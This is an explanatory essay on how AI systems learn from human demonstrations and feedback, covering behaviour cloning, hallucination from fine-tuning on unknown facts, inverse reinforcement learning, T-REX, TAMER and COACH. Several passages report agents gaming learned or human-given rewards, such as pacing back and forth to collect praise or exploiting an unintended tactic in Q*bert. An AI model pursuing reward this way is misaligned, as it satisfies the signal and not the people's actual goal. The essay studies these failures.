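A chatbot produces text, so anyone who can write can give it demonstrations without special equipment. These demonstrations are limited by how well people write and what they know.

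In behaviour cloning, the policy with the lowest loss is the one that best matches the recorded answers. If three-quarters of the writers explain a topic clearly and a quarter explain it badly, that policy will explain it badly about a quarter of the time. Training does not push the policy towards an answer better than all of theirs, because any probability given to such an answer is taken from the recorded ones, which raises the loss.

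Meta's researchers described both effects in *Llama 2* (2023), their account of training a family of chatbots. They started with public collections containing millions of example answers, but found many of them poor and got better results from a smaller number that they commissioned themselves. They stopped commissioning answers at 27,540. When they compared 180 of the human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good, so paying people to write more seemed unlikely to help much.

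Many of the researchers at first preferred written answers because they carry more information, but they changed their minds. Even skilled annotators (the paid workers who wrote and judged answers) varied a lot, and the model learned from their worst writing as well as their best. The researchers concluded that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators capped the model's performance.

The same annotators could still judge answers they could not have written. The researchers compared this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists. They shifted their effort to collecting comparisons, and eventually gathered more than 1.4 million.

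The researchers inferred the cap from experience and did not test it in a separate experiment. A model could also exceed it. If ten writers each make different mistakes, the most common answers could be better overall than any one writer's, and a model that usually gives those answers would outperform all ten. But this only helps with mistakes that the writers don't share. If none of them knows how to solve a problem, combining their answers will not normally solve it.

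### Demonstrating facts that the model lacks

Written demonstrations can also rely on knowledge the model lacks. A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and only later learns from written answers. The person writing an answer may know a fact or look it up, and usually can't tell whether the model has learned it. If it hasn't, the demonstration is an example of confidently stating something the model has no basis for. Many researchers suspected that this teaches models to hallucinate, or make plausible but false claims.

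Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on a Google model with short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of examples to show it the format, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts.

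The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the ones it already had. If training stopped when performance on separate test questions was at its best, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. The damage came with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues found that this formula predicted test accuracy well, in per cent:

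accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown facts, accuracy is about four percentage points lower when the model has learned all of them than when it has learned none.

The effect was most visible on questions the original model had always answered correctly. A copy trained only on unknown facts still got 95.6% of these right at the early stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98% throughout, so long training alone did not cause the drop.

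*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduced the decline and found that accuracy on old facts held steady when the training data contained no new ones. It defines a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, which is closer to forgetting than to what most people mean by making things up.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuned models, when asked a question they could not answer, imitated the answers their training data gave to other questions they could not answer. If the data answers such questions with a confident name or date, a model trained on it will tend to give a confident name or date too.

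How much this matters in ordinary chatbot training is less certain. Gekhman's worst results came after 50 passes over a set of only unknown facts, while Meta's researchers went through their written answers twice. Gekhman and colleagues also found that removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage without reducing performance. In real training data, though, one answer may mix facts the model has with facts it lacks. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) therefore checks each claim in an answer against the model's knowledge and changes the answer accordingly. The best answer to copy may differ between models, and a person writing the best answer they can has no way to allow for that.

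### Problems that nobody has solved

Even the best demonstrator cannot give an AI system a solution to copy for an open mathematical problem, because no one has solved it yet. Such problems test whether a system can go beyond what its teachers could show it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built a benchmark from 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied all of them, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them as particularly interesting and difficult. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

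Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one statement by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218, and proved the other in 16 hours for $247. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, for a total of 5. The benchmark run and the further attempts together cost over $220,000.

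The low score partly reflects the requirement to use Lean. For another Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. A system might therefore find a proof and still run out of money before writing it in Lean.

Other solutions followed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

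Astra did have some demonstrations to draw on. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including proofs of other theorems, and Epoch AI also gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. But nobody could have demonstrated the solutions to these particular problems. Epoch AI tested finished models, so it is unclear from its results how much of Astra's success came from copying human proofs and how much from reinforcement learning or other training.

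Lean also made these solutions unusually easy to recognise. Without such a check, experts have to judge the work themselves, which can be slow. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

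## Inferring the goal behind an imperfect demonstration

A novice using a robot arm to wrap a cable around a fixture fails about half the time, but anyone watching can see what she is trying to do. Behaviour cloning would copy her clumsy movements. A machine that could work out her goal could instead find its own way to reach it and become better at the task than she is.

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer, from a demonstrator's behaviour, the reward function they were pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a driver's wish to stay off the pavement applies on every road, while her steering angles are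 only useful on the roads she drove.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, list helicopter aerobatics among the method's successes. They add that its policies are often more robust than cloned ones, because the system practises during training. But the method needs a great deal of computation, since most algorithms have to solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem for every new guess at the reward function.

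### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell began with an ideal case. The expert always acts optimally, and the machine knows what she would do in every situation and where each action would lead. Number the actions so that the expert's choice is always action 1. Her policy is then optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each situation. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under action 1 and action a, respectively, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from each situation onwards. The condition therefore requires that she could never gain by taking another action once and then returning to her usual policy.

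Suppose a woman leaving work always turns left along the river, never right through an alley. If each path counts as one step and both end at her front door, the condition comes down to

reward(river) ≥ reward(alley)

A person who takes the river route instead of the alley may love the river (a reward of 10 against 0) or fear the alley (0 against −10). The difference matters if a third route opens through a park with a reward of 0. She would stay with the river if she loves it, but would be equally happy with the park if she only fears the alley. A reward function that gives the same reward everywhere, such as 0 or 5, also fits her choice, because it makes every route optimal. It would fit any other behaviour too, as long as the person's actions don't change how long the task lasts.

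*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on Ng and Russell's paper, explains why it barely helps to require that the expert's policy be the only optimal one. This requirement rules out the all-zero reward function but still allows others arbitrarily close to zero, such as one that assigns 0.001 to the river and 0 to the alley.

Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the candidates. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes it, they looked for the reward function under which the expert's action beats the next best by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards:

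maximise Σ (value of expert's action − value of next best action) − λ × Σ |R|

Both sums run over all situations, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each reward must stay within a fixed limit, or the margin could grow without end. Linear programming, a standard technique, solves this problem efficiently. For the walk home, with a limit of 10 and a small penalty, the rule gives the river a reward of 10 and the alley −10. These rewards imply that she loves the river and fears the alley, although either feeling alone would explain what she does.

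With a human demonstrator, the machine usually has only a limited number of trajectories and far too many situations to list. Ng and Russell's algorithm for this case describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the pavement:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ₁(s) is the value of the first feature in situation s, and α₁ is its weight. The algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy tried so far, trains a new policy using those weights, and repeats.

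Pieter Abbeel and Ng then showed that a learner can get round this ambiguity if it only needs to match the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), they assumed that the expert's goal is a weighted sum of known features. If the learner matches the expert's average total for each feature, it earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. For example, a car that matches the expert's speed and how often she brakes hard does as well as she does by her own standards, whether she cared about speed or comfort. But to do better than she does, the car has to know which of the two she would want more of.

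Researchers are still improving the algorithms that infer a reward function from demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) notes that most formulations of the problem are nonconvex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. It offers a convex version, which avoids this, and a way to choose the method's settings automatically. This makes the method easier to use, but reliably finding the best-fitting reward function doesn't establish that the person was pursuing it.

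### A model of people who slip

People don't always do what is best by their own standards. The usual model of an imperfect person, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to choose the best action.

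Suppose the short cut takes 10 minutes and the river path takes 15. If she cares only about time and each minute costs her one point, the two routes are worth −10 and −15. With β = 0.2,

P(short cut) = e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻³) ≈ 0.73

With β = 1 the probability is about 0.993.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. Suppose the river view is worth an unknown number of minutes, V, and she takes the river path on nine days out of ten. The formula then gives

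V − 5 = ln(9) / β

The view is worth about 7 minutes of walking to her if β = 1, and about 16 if β = 0.2. Her walks home are consistent with both values, so we need to observe other choices to tell which is right. If she also chooses between two dull routes that differ by five minutes, and takes the quicker one 73% of the time, β must be 0.2.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a more general result for a setting that leads to the same exponential rule. They showed that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. So if people's mistakes are random in this way, a machine can resolve the ambiguity by watching them in more situations.

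But many mistakes aren't random. Suppose the woman hates the walk but has never noticed the short cut, so she takes the river path 20 days in a row. With β = 0.2, for someone who knows both routes, the probability of doing this is about 4 in a trillion if she cares only about time, and 38% if she thinks the view is worth 20 minutes. A machine using this model would assign a probability close to 1 to her loving the view, and each further walk would raise it. A self-driving taxi with that reward function would take her home by the slower route.

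### Goals and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine cannot separate people's goals from their typical mistakes using behaviour alone. More data would not help, they argue, because the problem remains even if the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

They divide the person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all biases and gaps in knowledge. The machine knows only the resulting policy, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same one. Applied to the walk home, their argument allows at least five:

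| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To get home quickly | Sensibly, but without knowing the short cut |
| To get home as late as possible | With the same gap in knowledge, and always against her own wishes |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | Perfectly, one step at a time |
| To avoid exactly the movements she makes | As badly as possible, one step at a time |

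All five predict the same behaviour in every situation, including the one where a neighbour tells her about the short cut and she begins to use it. Any reward function can be made to fit, since the fixed routine works with all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine designed to help her does, some reward function consistent with all the evidence it has would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

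Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Because an explanation must reproduce all of the person's behaviour, its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The fixed routine and the two explanations about exact movements need only that shortest program and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

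A sensible explanation has to contain more because it must specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person would include the sizes of many such effects. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the explanation's length, so we cannot tell a goal from its opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

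Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the meaningless explanations are close to the shortest possible, and that a reversed goal is about as simple as the original. The proofs assume a programming language in which the few extra lines are short. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. In support, they point out that people disagree about what is rational, sometimes even with their own earlier judgements, and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour. If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible explanation is still only about as short as the others.

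### What has to be added

People judge each other's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine can't learn these assumptions from observation, so someone has to build them in.

One way is to list particular mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite researchers who modelled biases such as short-sighted planning and inferred them together with people's preferences. For the walk home, the machine could consider that the woman may want to save time but not know the short cut, in which case she would take the river path every day. If the machine began with only two explanations, this one and the view being worth 20 minutes to her, and thought them equally likely, 20 walks along the river would raise the probability of this one to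 73%. The machine could then mention the short cut and see what she does. But somebody has to think of the mistake in advance. Another team tried to avoid this by starting with a flexible planner that makes only random errors and adjusting it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this a promising first attempt.

A machine might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same move. A machine that could read the steps of her reasoning could tell whether she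 was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner. But to read them in a human brain, it would first have to know which activity represents "my chance of winning".

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a person and a robot who work together and both earn reward according to the person's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. This gives the person a reason to act in ways that teach the robot what she wants. For example, she might walk the short cut once to show that she approves of it, even on a day when she isn't going home.

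She could also say which route she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because an answer is also behaviour, and a person might always name the route she likes less. But it is far easier to assume that people usually name the option they prefer than to make assumptions about every bias in their behaviour.

### T-REX: ranking poor demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked for one extra piece of information of this kind, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to assign a reward to each observation so that better demonstrations get higher totals. For two clips i and j, the probability that j comes from the better demonstration is

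P(j better than i) = exp(Σ rⱼ) / (exp(Σ rᵢ) + exp(Σ rⱼ))

where Σ rᵢ and Σ rⱼ are the total rewards for the two clips. This is the noisy-choice formula again, now applied to the ranking, and Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of formula to fit a reward model to people's choices between clips. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the network's rewards.

Suppose Hopper travels one, two and three metres in three poor runs. A method that assumes the demonstrator was nearly optimal looks for a reward function under which three metres or less is a good result. A method that uses a ranking of the runs looks for a reward function that scores the third run above the first. Such a function is likely to increase with distance, and would then give ten metres a higher reward still. The ranking also rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since that gives every run the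 same total, and one that rewards shorter distances, unless the ranking itself was reversed.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using twelve demonstrations per game from game-playing programs at various stages of training. The reward network's input was the screen, with the score and number of lives hidden. For most games, the network trained on 6,000 pairs of short clips. The policy then trained for 50 million frames without access to the real score. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by game score in the main experiment, and in another they paid crowd workers to compare the demonstrations in pairs.

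| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranking by game score | T-REX, ranking by crowd workers | Accuracy of crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
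| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With the accurate ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. A version of behaviour cloning did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run probably scored lower.

T-REX could score well without finding the goal. Its largest gain was in Q\*bert, where the learned rewards matched the real score poorly. The policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the network learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, and Brown and colleagues suspect that its rewards did not carry over to better play.

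Results for simulated robots were also mixed. Given nine early attempts by a robot called Hopper, the best of which covered 3.7 units of distance, T-REX produced a policy that covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 achieved by training on the true reward. For a four-legged robot called Ant, T-REX was given at least twice as many demonstrations, the best of which covered 54.6 units, but its policy covered only 7.3.

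T-REX also worked with some human demonstrators. Given twelve games played by novices and ranked by score, it raised the best result from 4,210 to about 20,000 in Video Pinball and from 470 to 1,092 in Space Invaders. It failed at Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve mazes and competing objectives.

In all these cases except the crowd-worker experiment, the ranking came from an existing measure of success. Without such a measure, a person has to rank the demonstrations, and the machine learns from that person's judgement as well as from the demonstrator. The crowd workers saw pairs of videos and a short description of the game, and Brown and colleagues used the majority verdict of six workers on each pair. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Enduro, a racing game where the majority was right only 59% of the time, the score fell from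 587 to almost zero.

Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learning program's attempts without a judge, by assuming that later attempts were better. Hopper still covered 10.7 units. This worked because the program had trained on the true reward, so it had been improving at the right task. If a person had been practising the wrong technique, ranking their attempts this way would point towards the wrong goal.

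The same problem arises when people write answers for a chatbot to copy. If an answer contains a wrong date, the text doesn't show whether the writer intended that date or made a mistake. An evaluator can supply the missing information by ranking the answer below a correct one, but only if she notices the error.

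## How approval and disapproval become a training signal

When an evaluator watches a virtual dog take a step and presses a button marked "good", the learning algorithm receives a number, usually +1, and the time of the press. The dog could learn from this to seek more praise, to repeat the step whenever it stands in the same place, or to take the step a little more often than before. The designer has to decide in advance what evaluators mean by a press, because the number alone doesn't determine which of these the dog should learn.

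Designers have mostly treated approval or disapproval as a reward for the system to collect, a lasting label on an action, or a comment on whether the action was better than what the system usually does. Zhang and colleagues count interpreting this feedback correctly among the main challenges of learning from approval. If the designer misinterprets it, even honest feedback can teach the system the wrong behaviour.

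### Praise as a reward to collect

The simplest approach is to put the verdicts where the reward function would normally go. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next verdict, r₂ the one after it, and γ again the discount factor. This has worked in some cases. Zhang and colleagues describe an artificial arm that learned from verdicts of +0.5 and −0.5, with silence counting as 0. It learned useful policies when the evaluator was consistent and worse ones when the evaluator was not.

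But even a consistent evaluator can cause trouble. Suppose the dog is five steps from its goal, and the session ends when it gets there. The evaluator gives +1 for every step towards the goal and ignores steps back. Walking straight to the goal earns five verdicts, while stepping forward and back earns one verdict every two steps without end. With γ = 0.9, the totals are

straight to the goal: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 ≈ 4.1

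forward and back: 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.3

A policy that maximises the total reward will therefore pace up and down and never reach the goal. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and trace it to people's tendency to praise more than they criticise. If the evaluator gave −1 for each step back, pacing would earn only about 0.5.

One remedy is to discount later verdicts heavily. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, walking straight to the goal scores 1.9 and pacing scores 1.3. Knox and Stone found that heavy discounting was necessary in tasks that end at a goal. But the system then hardly looks ahead, so the evaluator has to look ahead for it by praising steps that only help later.

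Another remedy is to let the task continue after the dog reaches the goal. If the dog goes back to the start each time, walking straight to the goal earns praise about twice as often as pacing does. Knox and Stone (2014) report in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* that this change reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes solved it. People could then train programs that planned ahead. The problem returned when the program mainly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one. A program in a large, realistic task may have to work that way, because it cannot keep updating its estimate for every possible situation.

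### TAMER: predicting the verdict

Knox and Stone's best-known method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), sets the discount factor γ to zero. It treats a verdict as a lasting label on an action in a particular situation and does not add up future praise. Knox and Stone reasoned that evaluators already look ahead, and wrote that feedback can be "a complete judgement on the long-term desirability of recent behavior" (quoted in *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, 2019).

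TAMER first trains a model, Ĥ, to predict the verdict. It does this by making

Σ (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

as small as possible, where h is the evaluator's verdict on action a in situation s. The policy is then to take

the action a with the highest Ĥ(s, a)

a rule that also underlies a later proposal for more capable AI systems, called approval-directed agents. In the dog's case, the model predicts +1 for a step towards the goal and 0 for a step back, so the dog walks to the goal. Pacing has no advantage because the praise it would bring later doesn't count.

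The algorithm also has to work out which action a verdict refers to. People need time to notice what happened, judge it and press a button. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes about 18 actions in that window. TAMER divides the verdict among them according to how likely each delay is. If all delays in the window are equally likely, each action gets about an eighteenth of the verdict. When a person presses the button several times, each action's shares are added together.

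In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) tested TAMER on a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. One of the researchers trained it by pressing keys for +1 and −1, and it reached 120 points after 12 attempts at a level. Standard reinforcement learning from the game's own score had needed about 500 attempts to do as well, and a more elaborate version of it had needed about 50. The elaborate version eventually reached 149 points, close to the maximum, so human feedback made learning much faster but did not produce the best player.

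A later version, *Deep TAMER* (2017), used a neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling from the screen. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new system for fifteen minutes. Every system matched or beat the average score of the person who trained it. This supports the idea that people can teach a machine to outperform them, although two games may not have shown how well they could play with practice.

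### The virtual dog

TAMER works best if an action in a given situation always gets the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people are this consistent. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking through green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" as zero.

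The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task because of earlier training, and showed examples, but they had programmed every step in advance. In the first two runs, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third run, all the dogs took the roundabout route. The researchers then compared participants' verdicts on the first step of that run, which was the same for everyone.

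| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean verdict on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants who had seen the dog do worse (the bad group) tended to praise the step, while the alright and good groups tended to criticise it. Verdicts varied a lot within each group. The difference between the alright and good groups could be due to chance, but both differed clearly from the bad group.

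### COACH: using the verdict as the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a verdict is a comment on whether an action improves on the system's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. Many algorithms estimate the advantage from a reward function and use it to adjust the policy. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the evaluator's verdict in its place:

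change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α sets the size of the adjustment, and f is the evaluator's verdict. The last term is the direction to move θ that makes action a more likely. COACH therefore makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, without needing a model of the evaluator.

The difference from TAMER matters most as the system improves. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. A system that almost always picks the worst action averages about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of +5. Once the system almost always picks the best action, it averages about 10, and the middle action's advantage falls to −5.

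| Action | Verdict while the system usually picks the worst | Verdict once it usually picks the best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (worth 0) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Middle (worth 5) | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Best (worth 10) | +10 | 0 | +5 |

TAMER's model minimises squared error, so it predicts the average of the verdicts it has received. If half the verdicts on the middle action come from each period, the average is zero, the same as if the evaluator had no opinion, even though she had a clear and sensible one both times. COACH uses each verdict as it arrives, so it makes the middle action more likely at first and less likely later.

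Averages can also rank the actions in the wrong order, because the two periods rarely contribute equally. Suppose the system tries the best action once early on and gets +10, then settles on it and gets two verdicts of 0. The average falls to 3.3, below the middle action's +5 from early on, so a system that picks the highest average would switch to the middle action. This wouldn't happen if the evaluator gave no verdict instead of a 0 and the algorithm ignored the silence.

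MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, praising it with many rapid presses that added up to a large total. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the evaluator praised it with a single press, it drove forward. One press was much less than the model had predicted for staying still, so the praise lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise, even a single press, makes an action more likely.

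The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but only the three simplest with TAMER. The evaluator taught one of the other two with a technique from animal training, first training the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally giving a special verdict of +4. COACH applied ordinary verdicts mainly to the last second or so of behaviour, but it spread the +4 back over several minutes, enough to cover everything the robot had done to get there. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. The evaluator was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH was designed for, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work for a novice.

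The dog experiment also leaves some doubt about COACH's central assumption that verdicts equal the advantage. It shows only that verdicts depend on the system's current behaviour. An action the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave the alright dog −18.3 for starting on its usual route. They may have been criticising it for failing to improve.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied what happens when an algorithm makes a wrong assumption about what an evaluator's feedback means. They simulated evaluators who reported each action's immediate reward, whether it was correct, or its advantage. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it never adds them up. The original COACH can also settle on a worse policy than necessary because it weights distant rewards the same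 as early ones, even when the task requires discounting. A modified version, E-COACH, corrects this, and Shah and colleagues proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback. Their proofs assume that the evaluator sticks to one kind throughout, but a real person might praise effort one minute and accuracy the next.

### How people give feedback

Several studies have found that people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. They may get tired or bored, or they may see no need to keep praising what the system now does reliably. COACH's interpretation of feedback predicts the second, since the advantage of an action falls to zero as the system adopts it. If the system instead treats feedback as reward to maximize, the decline is a problem, because the reward for correct behaviour shrinks as the system improves.

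Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Knox and others designed a system to behave worse whenever its evaluator gave less feedback. The evaluators responded with more feedback, so fatigue alone did not explain why they had been giving less. But the system's performance suffered, and a product designed to make mistakes to get more feedback would be hard to justify.

Silence is also ambiguous. Imagine an evaluator who praises 80% of correct actions but criticises only 10% of wrong ones. If correct and wrong actions are equally common, her silence means that the action was wrong with a probability of

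0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If someone criticises 80% of wrong actions and praises 10% of correct ones, their silence probably means the action was correct. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that some people mostly criticise, others mostly praise, and some give hardly any feedback, and that experience of training pets affects how a person gives feedback. In another study they describe, researchers changed what silence meant by telling evaluators how the system would interpret it, and the system learned well only if its algorithm used the same interpretation. Some algorithms estimate each evaluator's habits as they go. TAMER, as Li and colleagues used it, stopped learning during silence and resumed at the next key press.

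The length of the delay depends on the task as well as the person. COACH assumed a delay of about 0.2 seconds on TurtleBot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to a neural network that learned from the screen of the video game Minecraft. A delay of just over a second worked better there. They also dropped the usual random variation in the system's actions during training and had it always take the most probable one, because evaluators couldn't make sense of the random changes.

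The tendency to praise, which causes praise loops, appears in several studies. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly. In their own pilot study, 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. The robot succeeded, or nearly did, in half of the recordings and clearly failed in the rest. On average, participants gave 1.71 times as much praise as criticism when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 times as much when it had a cute one with large eyes, though this difference could be due to chance. The excess of praise doesn't prove that participants misjudged the robot, since a failed attempt can include some good movements, but several made encouraging comments,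 such as that the robot "is trying his best".

Eggers and colleagues tried to correct for this by modifying TAMER. Their version checks the evaluator's praise against the task's true reward and, if too much of the praise is undeserved, randomly turns some of it into criticism. In a small grid game where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, the modified system scored higher than the original. But a task with a known reward function has little need for an evaluator, so the correction would be more useful if it could detect undeserved praise without that function.

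Some feedback is unusable. Li and colleagues asked 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train Mario for up to 15 minutes. They discarded data from 53 people who misunderstood the instructions, pressed the two feedback keys at random after getting stuck, or interrupted their relatives. Cameras recorded the participants' faces, and a network learned to predict their key presses from their expressions. In a simulation, a system could learn from these predictions alone, which suggests that a smile or a frown could one day provide some of the missing feedback when people press nothing.

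### KTO: verdicts on a language model's answers

Chatbot evaluators usually judge a whole answer, as users do when they click thumbs up or down. Developers often collect these judgments first and train on them later, so evaluators can't adjust their judgments as the model improves. The training algorithm still has to determine how much a "good" should raise the probability of an answer, and when to stop raising it.

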